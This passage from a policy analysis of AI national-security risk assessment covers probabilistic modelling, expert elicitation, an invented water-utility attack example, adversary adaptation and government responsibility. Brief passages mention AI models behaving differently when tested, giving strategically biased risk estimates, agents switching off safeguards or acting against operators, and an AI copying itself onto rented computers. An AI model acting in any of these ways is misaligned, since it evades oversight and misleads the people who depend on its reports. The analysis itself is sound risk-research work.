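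The third step is to estimate the four quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, mostly from records of past attacks. A specialist then reviews the figures. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities before sending them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, although a test with one reviewer is very small.

In the fourth step, the analyst chooses evidence of how much AI would change each quantity. Murray and colleagues used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because anyone can repeat them cheaply on a new AI model. Trials that compare people working with and without AI are more informative, but they are slow and their results are soon out of date.

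The fifth step uses expert elicitation, a structured way of getting estimates from specialists when data are scarce. The experts estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to succeed in writing the malware if a given task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

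Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many times. An analyst might use the resulting spread of totals to report 90% confidence that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. The spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about averages, so it probably understates risks in which a few rare disasters cause most of the damage.

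### The water utility in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the calculation works and say nothing about the real risk.

Suppose ten criminal groups each try to attack a country's regional water utilities twice a year. A group has to get through four stages to halt the water supply.

| Stage | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the office network | 20% | 20% |
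| Cross from there to the industrial network | 25% | 40% |
| Take over the controls | 20% | 25% |
| Keep the water off despite attempts to run the pumps by hand | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 0.5% | 1% |

AI helps only with the two middle stages, where these groups lack knowledge. Suppose it also saves them enough time to make three attempts a year.

Without AI, the ten groups make 40 attempts in two years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. The table shows this case and three others, with the likelihood score each would receive in the UK's register. On that scale, 5–25% scores 4 and anything higher scores 5.

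| Case | Attempts a year | Chance each succeeds | Expected events a year | Period | Chance of at least one | UK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 0.5% | 0.1 | Two years | 18% | 4 |
| Attackers use AI | 30 | 1% | 0.3 | Two years | 45% | 5 |
| No AI, longer period | 20 | 0.5% | 0.1 | Five years | 39% | 5 |
| Attackers and defenders use AI | 30 | 0.5% | 0.15 | Two years | 26% | 5 |

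AI raises the score from 4 to 5, but so does extending the period from two years to five without AI. A reader who saw only the scores might attribute to AI an increase caused by the longer period. An assessor should therefore compare the cases with and without AI over the same period, and also give the yearly rate.

In the last case, the utilities use AI to spot intruders sooner, which halves the chance of a break-in to the office network and brings the overall chance of success back to 0.5%. This removes about 70% of the increase that AI caused. The score stays at 5 because 26% is just over the boundary, so a minister who looked only at scores would see no benefit from the defence.

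The definition of the event matters just as much. The table covers an attack on any regional utility in the country. If there are 50 of them and attackers choose at random, a particular utility has about a 0.4% chance of being the victim within two years without AI (a score of 2) and a 1.2% chance with it (a score of 3). Both sets of figures are correct, but a national planner needs the table's and the utility's manager needs the lower ones.

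The assessor also needs an estimate of harm. Suppose experts think a halt would most likely cost $30 million, but could cost as little as $10 million or as much as $200 million. The distribution that Murray and colleagues use for such quantities has a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, which here is $55 million. The mean is well above the most likely figure because the highest estimate is so far above it. Expected harm is $5.5 million a year without AI and $16.5 million with it, so AI adds $11 million a year.

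The breakdown also shows where money would do the most good. If utilities trained enough staff to run the pumps by hand that the last stage succeeded only 10% of the time, an attempt by a group with AI would have a 0.2% chance of success. The chance of a halt in two years would fall to 11%, which is lower than before the criminals had AI. Expected harm would fall by $13.2 million a year, so the training would be worth funding if it cost less than that per year.

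### What the cyber models found

The same group applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. As noted in the discussion of actors, the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of them, with no consistent advantage for weak or strong attackers. How the group produced these figures affects how much readers should trust them.

Murray and colleagues based their risk estimates on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They made one set of estimates for the best AI at the time, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and another for AI that could reliably do every task in both. The estimated risks were considerably higher in the second set. AI models have improved so much since then that the second set is probably the closer guide to risk in December 2026.

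The AI available at the time increased risk the most for phishing by amateurs. Phishing uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving away money or passwords, and AI could write personalized messages and collect information about the victims. Across the nine attacks, AI increased risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, raising the chance of success or increasing the damage, depending on the attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because criminals who attack more often risk drawing more police attention.

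Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of the increases to estimate how much each cause contributed. In the water example, AI multiplies the number of attempts by 1.5 and the chance of success by 2, so it triples the expected number of events. The extra attempts account for 37% of the increase (log 1.5 ÷ log 3), and the higher chance of success accounts for the other 63%. A utility with these results should worry more about the quality of attacks than about their number.

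Two attacks had a lower estimated risk with AI than without it: espionage by the most capable states, and ransomware against large companies. This is partly because AI tools might mislead or slow down attackers who are already skilled. It is probably also partly an artefact of the experts giving narrower ranges for attacks with AI, because narrowing a range that is skewed towards high values lowers its mean. If an expert kept $30 million as the most likely cost of halting a water utility but narrowed the range to $20–40 million, the mean would fall from $55 million to $30 million, even though the expert had no new reason to think the attack less harmful.

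Those narrower ranges came from a language model. Human experts made the estimates for attackers using AI in only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small businesses. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed each had to provide 50 sets of estimates for that attack. For the other eight, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different experts.

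In the ransomware case, where simulated and human experts could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as high. The results for the other eight attacks may therefore be too low. The human answers also had problems. For example, one expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value.

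None of the nine cases matches the water example. In two of them, the group of targets includes water utilities, but the attackers are state-sponsored teams, not criminals. A water regulator could reuse the structure of these calculations but would need its own numbers.

### Broad bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives up precision to cover more risks. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers trace the ways a complex system might fail and estimate the probability of each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind, on accidents at nuclear power stations, in 1975. The method works best when engineers know a system's parts and how each can fail, which they seldom do for a general-purpose AI model.

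Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from the AI system's characteristics: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each characteristic, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly get while the others stayed the same. The assessor considers harm from competence as well as from failure. For example, an AI agent at a water utility might misread a sensor, or it might skillfully complete its task by switching off a safeguard that was in the way.

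The assessor then gives each scenario one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. A table converts these into a risk level from 0 to 9. To estimate likelihood, the assessor can multiply the chance that the AI has the ability, the chance that someone would then misuse it, and the chance that the misuse would cause harm.

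Such wide bands suit risks for which nobody could defend a more exact figure. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. But the bands are too wide for many ordinary decisions. All four cases in the water example would fall into the top likelihood level, which covers odds of 1 in 10 or higher, so a regulator could not use that level to see how much AI had raised the likelihood or how much a defence had lowered it.

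The approach also errs on the side of caution. When team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, they keep the highest well-argued estimate, and the summary for each group of characteristics reports only its worst scenario. This makes a serious danger harder to overlook, but a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same headline result as a system with twenty, and readers can tell them apart only by checking the accompanying count of scenarios. The method is therefore most useful for deciding which risks deserve a detailed calculation like the one for water.

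### Five threats put to Australian experts

An Australian study applied the UK government's method to AI. The UK does not do this itself because it treats AI as a chronic risk, without a likelihood score. The immediate question was whether existing regulators could handle the risks. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until the government had identified the gaps in existing rules.

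The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) explains that 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats on a national scale. One was "unreliable agent actions", meaning people depending on AI agents that do not work as they should. Others included agents taking unauthorised actions and misuse of open-weight models. The five threats are narrower than the 24 categories that 272 experts rated in the MIT AI Risk Repository's study, and each describes how harm comes about, which makes it easier to ask which regulator is responsible.

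Most of the experts judged current measures inadequate for each of the five threats. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 86% thought the measures inadequate for misuse of open-weight models, while 8% thought them adequate. For unauthorised actions by agents, the shares were 80% and 11%.

These percentages measure agreement among experts about policy, not the probability of harm. A threat could have weak protections and still be unlikely. The percentages are useful to an official who wants to know where regulators' responsibilities end, but much less useful for deciding how much to spend on each threat.

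Even if the organisers had chosen the 64 people at random, the 86% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is too wide to show that experts worry more about open-weight models than about unauthorised actions. People who agree to assess AI threats may also be more concerned about them than other specialists. The results have since become part of a campaign. Good Ancestors, which helped to organise Australians for AI Safety, included an expert assessment of the five threats in *Horizon 2*, its submission to the Australian government. The experts may still be right, but a government relying on the study should repeat it with people from the water, health and banking sectors who would have to deal with the consequences.

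### Opponents who adapt

All of these methods come from fields where the hazards, such as valve failures, don't change in response to what engineers write about them, but attackers adapt.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in a 2008 article that assessing terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence can lead to large errors when the three are treated as independent. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against half of a country's water utilities and never against the other half. The average is 1%, but attackers who can tell the two groups apart will attack only the weak ones and succeed 2% of the time. An analyst who multiplied the averages would expect half as many successful attacks as would occur.

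Cox also doubted that analysts can meaningfully put a probability on an intelligent opponent's decision, because the opponent is still gathering information and may respond to the defender's actions. He preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the attacker with the worst options.

The US National Research Council raised a similar objection the same year in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. DHS had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices, such as which disease to use, much as an engineer would estimate the chance of a part failing. The council's reviewers wanted DHS to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries. They advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected the assessment's faults.

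AI strengthens the objection because both sides' tools now change within months. Murray and colleagues left the defenders' response out of their nine cases because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster. They also expect easier attacks to attract more people, but they did not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. If AI's help drew another five groups into attacking water utilities, for example, the chance of a halt within two years would rise from 45% to 60%.

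A single attack can last for weeks while attacker and defender respond to each other, but most current risk models represent only one likely route against one fixed defence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed problems like this. Analysts could model the responses, for example by simulating many interacting attackers and defenders. But each response they add needs its own estimates, and there is little evidence for most of them.

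The problem is more serious for some actors than for others. Many criminal groups look for money wherever they can get it, so their combined behaviour may be fairly steady over a year or two, even though each group's choices are hard to predict. Insurers price burglary cover on the same principle. But a state that has hidden access to a water system and is waiting for a crisis could change the risk overnight with a single decision. For a state, it makes more sense to estimate what it could do if it decided to act, and to consider separately what might lead it to act.

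In either case, the assessor can repeat the calculation for several possible futures, as the water example does for defenders who use AI. This shows whether a decision depends on assuming that the other side won't adapt. It is much simpler than the models Cox recommended, but it won't reveal a clever response that nobody thought of.

### Test scores and real harm

Many things have to happen between a model solving a hacking puzzle and someone being harmed. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks most useful as a sign that a model has an ability, and poor evidence of how often people would use it or with what results. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and developers may tune them to do well on it.

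In the nine cyber cases, for example, phishing showed the largest increase in risk, even though neither of the two benchmarks tests whether AI can deceive people. That result may well be right, but the language model that stood in for human experts had to infer it from AI's performance at other skills. The calculations also assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities. If a developer's safeguards stop some attackers, the assessor should add a factor for the chance of getting around the safeguards.

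Defenders of the method can reply that somebody has to infer harm from test results anyway. A minister who reads that a new model has solved 80% of a benchmark will form some view of the danger, and nobody will be able to check the reasoning behind it. If an analyst writes down that a test result raises an attacker's chance of crossing into an industrial network from 25% to 40%, an engineer can dispute that specific estimate.

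Some of the estimates also lead to testable predictions. According to one risk model, each ransomware group will launch substantially more attacks once AI can do every task in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the increase would be large enough for security companies to notice. They also hope to publish experts' predictions before trials that compare people with and without AI, so that the predictions can be checked against the results.

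Testing the predictions will be difficult, because AI and criminal methods are changing at the same time, and an increase in attacks could have other causes. Criminals are also using AI for more of their ordinary work, and investigators often can't tell, so fewer recent attacks will show what the same groups would achieve without it. Assessors should preserve their records from before about 2024, even if those records look out of date.

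### Precise numbers from weak evidence

A figure like 45% looks more exact than the evidence behind it. One expert might think that 0.1% of attempts on a water utility would succeed with AI, and another might think 1.9%. Averaging their rates gives the 1% used in the example, and so a 45% chance of a halt over two years. But the first expert's rate alone gives a 6% chance and the second's gives 68%. The average of those two chances is 37%, eight points lower.

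Workshop participants doubted that more detailed calculations would help. If the evidence is poor, extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy. It also adds to the connections that analysts should consider. Five quantities form 10 pairs that might rise and fall together, and ten form 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

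A harder problem is that nobody can check the most important estimates. Analysts can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that governments most want to prevent have never happened. Using simulated experts is also partly circular, because an AI model then helps to estimate the danger from AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might give biased answers, perhaps even strategically. Murray and Wisakanto both helped to write the workshop paper, so the developers of the methods accept some of these limits themselves.

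Analysts who do not use numbers usually use words such as "significant", which avoid false precision only because nobody can tell what they rule out. If analysts predict that AI will increase losses tenfold and losses hardly change, they know that something in their calculation was wrong, whereas almost any result could be consistent with a prediction of "significantly" higher losses.

Analysts can also separate the conclusions that depend on uncertain figures from those that don't. In the water example, training staff to run the pumps by hand cuts the expected number of halts by 80%, whether there are five criminal groups or fifty and however much AI helps them. This holds as long as the training reduces the probability of the last stage from 50% to 10%, so a utility should test that reduction in an exercise before debating the other figures.

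The workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several risk models instead of one. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models. Two models might produce different estimates of the yearly damage but the same answer about which of three defences would reduce it most, and that may be enough for a minister with a fixed budget. If the answers about the defences also differ, the difference shows which assumption to investigate next.

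The standard of evidence should also depend on the decision. Any set of scenarios leaves some out, so adding up their risks usually gives a lower limit on the total risk. A lower limit can justify spending money on a defence, since the true benefit is probably greater. To show that an AI model is safe enough to release, an assessor would instead need estimates that are more likely to be too high than too low, because the missing scenarios might be the dangerous ones.

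### Putting the estimate into words

The sentence about criminals and water utilities has so far said only that they "could" halt one. With the invented numbers, the assessor could now write:

*Between December 2026 and December 2028, there is roughly a 40% chance that criminal groups using AI will halt at least one regional water utility. Without AI, the chance would be about 20%. We have low confidence in these figures. Our experts' answers range from 6% to 68%, because they disagree about how often an attack would succeed. If utilities' own AI halves the attackers' success rate, the chance falls to about 25%. If utilities also train staff to run the pumps by hand, it falls further, and this is the cheapest measure we considered.*

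The 40% is a rounded figure between the two averages of 37% and 45%, because the evidence did not justify choosing one over the other. In the standard terms of UK intelligence analysts, AI has turned a "highly unlikely" event into a "realistic possibility". From those two phrases alone, an official would learn only that the danger has grown. The full paragraph also gives the official something to buy, a disagreement to resolve and a date by which it will have started to become clear whether the experts were right.

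## What narrow assessments miss and how to combine them

The paragraph about water utilities covers one harm. A government could write twenty equally careful assessments and still be unprepared, because one risk might trigger another or AI might invalidate an assumption common to all twenty. The Federation of American Scientists makes the first criticism, and Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos make the second.

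### Risks that cross domains

For about seventy years, governments mostly dealt with catastrophic risks separately, with one treaty for nuclear proliferation and another for chemical weapons. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that this approach works badly for AI because AI risk arises when capable tools interact with the institutions and infrastructure around them, and "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor." AI connects systems that used to be separate and leaves people less time to notice a problem spreading from one to another.

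The study gives examples from each of its domains. In biology, an early-warning system that uses AI might have difficulty distinguishing an engineered outbreak from a natural one, especially if someone had manipulated its data. A biological assessment would cover the disease and a cyber assessment would cover the manipulation, but possibly neither would cover how the two together delayed a health ministry's response.

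A cyberattack on the electricity grid could cut power to the AI that an army uses for surveillance. Armed forces also rent computing from commercial cloud providers, so an attack on a civilian data centre can weaken the military. The study cites Iran's targeting of Amazon data centres.

The military and nuclear examples are the most alarming. In a conventional war, AI might help target a command post or sensor that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy could take the strike as an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons. If both sides use AI to interpret events, a fault in one side's system may look to the other like a deliberate move, and false reports spread by a third party could make the mistake harder to correct.

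These examples draw on a theory of accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984. Perrow argued that people should expect serious accidents in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and affect one another faster than operators can work out what is wrong. Such accidents can happen even when each part works as designed. Automated trading programs, for example, can together cause sudden market swings, a danger that testing each program separately would not reveal.

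Other researchers were more hopeful after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that organisations can run hazardous systems safely if staff stay alert, learn from small failures and can stop work when something looks wrong. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that these habits will transfer easily to AI, because many organisations share the same systems and nobody fully understands how the models work.

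The study describes plausible chains of events, but most are hypothetical, and it does not estimate how often they would happen. One of its best real cases is NotPetya, malware that spread automatically in 2017 far beyond its original target and caused more than $10 billion in damage. NotPetya did not depend on AI, so it shows that harm can spread through connected systems but not that AI makes this more common. The study also sorts its worst cases by domain before describing the links between them, which suggests that domains are still a sensible place to start.

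### Warning about a class of threats

Groups across the US government, its laboratories and think tanks are studying particular AI threats, such as new ways to disrupt nuclear command or attack supply chains. Generous and colleagues see two problems with relying on this work. First, analysts may have to work out how to create a threat in order to describe it in detail, and it is often easier to give useful warning about a whole class of threats. Second, a government that deals with one threat after another may believe it is safe from what they call "a tsunami of change".

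Their alternative is to study the technical environment, meaning what it takes to make an advance and who can afford it. One example is the cheap AI research described in the discussion of time horizons. It could let a country seek a breakthrough without the best people in several fields, as long as answers are easy to check. The paper's examples include codebreaking, submarine detection and the design of shaped charges, which are explosives that focus their blast to pierce armour.

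A defence ministry could use this warning without knowing how an enemy would make the breakthrough. It could list the systems that would fail if somebody solved a problem of this kind, and then decide which need a backup. A narrow assessment of one new submarine sensor would give a better estimate for that sensor but would miss sensors developed later.

The same approach reveals a change that could affect many threats at once. Deterrence works only if attackers expect to be caught. Generous and colleagues suggest that AI could lead to weapons that are very hard to trace, or help an attacker spread false stories about who was responsible. States might then attempt more attacks of several kinds, even if they were no better at carrying them out.

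They want the US nuclear weapons laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where large numbers of agents would look for new threats and defences. They argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer would find, so somebody has to run them to find out. They also guess that adversaries are already using agents to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, or soon will be, but offer no evidence. Their own laboratory would probably benefit from the investment. Still, the experiment would be a fair test of their argument. If the agents worked for a year on problems whose solutions are easy to check and found nothing useful, the case for deep changes to defence would be weaker, although the public might never hear the result.

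### Testing the broader view

Many of the risks in these two works would fit into a narrow assessment once somebody thought of them. An attack on the grid that disables an army's surveillance has an actor, a target and a result, and the UK's register already includes eight linked scenarios. The difficulty is the number of possible links. Six domains form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, and each pair or group could produce several scenarios.

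Other risks would fit poorly into narrow assessments, however many a government wrote. If two states go to war because their AI systems misread each other, no single actor caused the war. If institutions hand decisions to AI one at a time until people have little influence left, assessors have no single event to date or score. Many scenarios also assume that attackers can be identified, and the fear that this will become harder is best treated as a doubt about that assumption.

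The broader judgements are weaker guides to action. An official who reads that AI risks are converging can't tell from that what to buy or rehearse, and it is hard to think of an event that would prove the statement wrong. Generous and colleagues claim that the United States cannot preserve its security on its present course, but they give no date or probability. Officials can use these claims to justify general measures, such as hiring technical staff, but not to decide which protection a water utility should pay for first.

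They are more useful for checking a set of narrow assessments. The Federation of American Scientists suggests five questions for policymakers, including what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk and whether it would arrive in time to act on. Officials could apply these two questions to the convergence argument by recording whether the harm from each serious AI incident spread to a second sector. If nearly every incident over the next two years stayed within a single sector, that would be some evidence that links between domains matter less than the study suggests. It would be of little help in judging the risk of rare catastrophes, for which the evidence might come too late.

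### A grid of ninety cells

A grid is a simple way to see what a set of narrow assessments covers. With six domains, five actors and three time horizons (up to two years, two to ten years, and beyond ten), it has 90 cells.

The assessor should fill only some of the cells, starting with those where the harm could be serious and an official has a decision to make. In the six-step method for estimating risk, a single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. At that rate, one panel would need seven and a half years to cover 90 cells, and its first assessments would expire long before it finished. For cells beyond ten years, the assessor can record the assumptions behind long-lived commitments instead of probabilities.

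The table shows the 30 cells for the next two years, as an imaginary government might complete them.

| | Lone amateurs | Criminal and terrorist groups | Foreign states | The government's own mistakes | AI agents acting against their operators' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks on computer networks** | Assessed | Assessed | Assessed | Set aside | Not assessed |
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Assessed | Assessed | Other team | Set aside | Not assessed |
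| **Nuclear command and warning** | Set aside | Set aside | Other team | Other team | Not assessed |
| **Military decision support** | Set aside | Set aside | Other team | Assessed | Not assessed |
| **Influence campaigns** | Set aside | Not assessed | Assessed | Set aside | Not assessed |
| **AI that helps run essential services** | Not assessed | Assessed | Assessed | Not assessed | Assessed |

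Each entry marked "other team" should include the team's name, and each marked "set aside" should include a reason. The rows also need rules to prevent double counting. Here, any attack through a computer network belongs in the first row, whatever its target, so the attack on a water utility appears only once. The last row covers AI that the utility relies on, such as software that controls the chlorine.

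This government has assessed ten cells and left eight blank. Five of the eight are in the last column, which suggests that no one in government is responsible for AI agents except where they help run essential services. Someone reading only the ten finished assessments would probably not notice this gap. The blank in the first row is the most urgent to fill, since it covers intrusions like the one OpenAI's models carried out at Hugging Face.

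Cells that haven't been assessed should be labelled "not assessed" in the version that ministers see. If they are left white or green, a busy reader may assume that the risk is low. The government can keep the full grid internal and publish a shorter version, so that adversaries don't learn where it isn't looking.

The assessor can then look for links between the finished assessments. Ten cells form 45 pairs, and for each pair the assessor asks whether the event in either cell would make the other more likely, more harmful or harder to handle. Most pairs will take a minute or two. A few will warrant a scenario that combines both events, such as a network attack that cuts power to an AI system used to help choose targets. Comparing pairs won't reveal a domain or an actor that nobody put on the grid, so the assessor should also check the grid's headings against a broad list of AI risks.

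### One cause behind many risks

Each assessment should record what its estimate depends on, which might be a particular AI model, a cloud provider, a safeguard, or an assumption, such as that a state can identify its attackers. The assessor can then sort the cells by these dependencies to see what could raise many risks at once. In the table, the release of one open-weight model with strong hacking and biological skills could affect four assessed cells, those for amateurs and organised groups in the first two rows. Its developer could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

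Shared causes make it misleading to combine risks as if they were independent. Suppose a government has assessed five risks and given each a 10% chance of causing an emergency over two years. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one emergency is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Adding the five chances gives 0.5, which is the average number of emergencies rather than the chance of having at least one.

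Now suppose all five risks depend heavily on whether a powerful open-weight model appears, which has a 20% chance. If it appears, each risk has a 42% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, because 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%, so the five separate assessments would look the same.

| | Five independent risks | Five risks that depend on one model |
|---|---|---|
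| Average number of emergencies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 41% | 26% |
| Chance of three or more | 0.9% | 7% |

An official who assumed independence would overestimate the chance of at least one emergency and underestimate the chance of three or more by a factor of about eight. If the country's response teams can handle only two emergencies at a time, the underestimate is much more dangerous.

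A shared cause also affects which measures are worth paying for. If the government could halve the chance of the model's release, from 20% to 10%, each of the five risks would fall from 10% to 6%. A department that looked only at its own risk would see a fall of four percentage points and might decide that the measure cost too much, so someone has to add up the benefits across all five. If the government can't influence the release, it can still make the release an indicator in all five assessments, so that they are all reopened if it happens.

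### Preparing for consequences that many risks share

Even with a good grid, some harms will come from scenarios nobody wrote. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in an older edition of the UK register that no assessment can identify every possible risk. It therefore looks for consequences that many of the assessed risks share, such as mass casualties, contaminated places and the loss of critical services, and builds general abilities to deal with them. The UK government's examples of these abilities include national stockpiles and expert response teams.

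If 300,000 people lose their water supply, they need tankers whether the cause was a criminal, a faulty AI agent or a burst main. Paying for tankers therefore also gives some protection against risks the assessor did not examine. To decide which general abilities to fund, a planner can list the consequences described in the finished assessments and look for those that appear most often or do the most harm.

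This hedge is weaker when several emergencies happen together, because they compete for the same tankers and staff. The UK government advises infrastructure operators to consider how their plans would work if, for example, power and water failed at the same time. In the five-risk example, a planner who assumed independence would see little reason to prepare for three emergencies at once, but the 7% chance might justify a larger reserve.

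Planning for consequences can also draw attention away from prevention. The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry found that earlier plans had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease instead of stopping it from spreading (summarised in NHS Providers, 2024). A government that bought only tankers and hospital beds would make the same mistake with AI, since safeguards on models and checks on people who order dangerous materials may prevent some of the harm.

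The usual emergency capabilities would be of little use against some AI risks. Tankers and stockpiles would not help officials find and shut down an AI model that was copying itself onto rented computers, so that risk needs its own plan and legal powers. A nuclear war that began with a false warning has to be prevented, because no response could undo much of the damage.

The inquiry also criticised British planners for relying on a single scenario, influenza, and for not adequately considering how one emergency can set off others. In its July 2025 progress report, the UK government (2025) described work on both problems. The Cabinet Office was developing a digital version of the national assessment that lets officials analyse the connections between risks, although only its own teams could use it at that stage. It had also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to examine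 how well the country could respond to a wider range of scenarios. Both projects could help with AI risks that have no entry of their own in the national assessment.

### Who is responsible for the gaps

A blank cell will probably stay blank until someone is responsible for filling it. In the UK government, a lead department plans for each risk in the national assessment, so a risk missing from the assessment may have no department planning for it.

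The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, last updated in August 2023, lists 46 types of emergency and leaves out a few for security reasons. It has no entry for AI. The list mostly assigns responsibility by what has gone wrong. If criminals used AI to cut off water in England, the environment department would lead. If they disrupted the banks, the Treasury would lead, and if they disrupted the phone network, the science and technology department, DSIT, would lead.

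This works well when AI is a new cause of a familiar emergency, because the people who understand water are still the right ones to restore it. It works less well if one faulty AI agent disrupts all three services. Each department would deal with the effects in its own sector, but the list doesn't show who would find and stop the agent. DSIT would be an obvious choice, since it keeps the government's AI risk register. When it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice and coordinates the response in the meantime. It would be better to choose the lead department before an emergency, because a fast-moving agent could do more damage while officials decided.

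The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing lead departments for whole-system emergencies and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The UK government kept the lead departments because they have the expertise and sector relationships, but it made the Cabinet Office joint leader for each whole-system risk. Internal plans for each catastrophic risk now indicate when the Cabinet Office should take over the response. This seems a reasonable compromise, but an AI failure might do moderate damage in five sectors without reaching the takeover threshold in any one plan, so somebody should test the thresholds against that case.

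In the United States, the government may also fail to anticipate an AI crisis. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, warns that such a crisis could affect infrastructure, finance and defence at the same time and cut across agencies' responsibilities. Most of the expertise needed to anticipate one is in private companies, which at the time shared information with the government largely by choice. They also had reasons to share less, because a company that looks for dangers in its models and reports them can appear more reckless than a competitor that keeps quiet. One developer had reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

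Egan and colleagues propose making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the lead agency for AI risks across the government. They would give it $59.2 million a year, compared with the $10–20 million it received in fiscal year 2025. They argue that abilities that first appear in the leading models soon reach cheaper, foreign and open-weight ones, so CAISI could test the leading models and warn many agencies at once about what a wider range of actors will be able to do. This could help with the problem of shared causes. They also want a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary arrangements fail.

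CAISI could establish that a model is proficient with industrial controls, but it would not know how many utilities can run their pumps by hand. Egan and colleagues accept this and expect other agencies to keep their own specialists. They propose coordinating the agencies through a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The group would report regularly to Congress.

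These proposals do more to make agencies aware of risks than to settle who is responsible for them. If CAISI warned that a new model had raised five risks, the five agencies responsible for those risks could still disagree about who should pay for a measure that helped them all. The working group would be a natural place to settle this. It could maintain the grid, assign every blank cell and shared cause to an agency with a deadline, and require any agency that refused a cell to explain why in writing. For example, it might assign the table's blank cell for AI agents and computer networks to CISA, have CAISI test the agents, and ask for a first assessment within three months.
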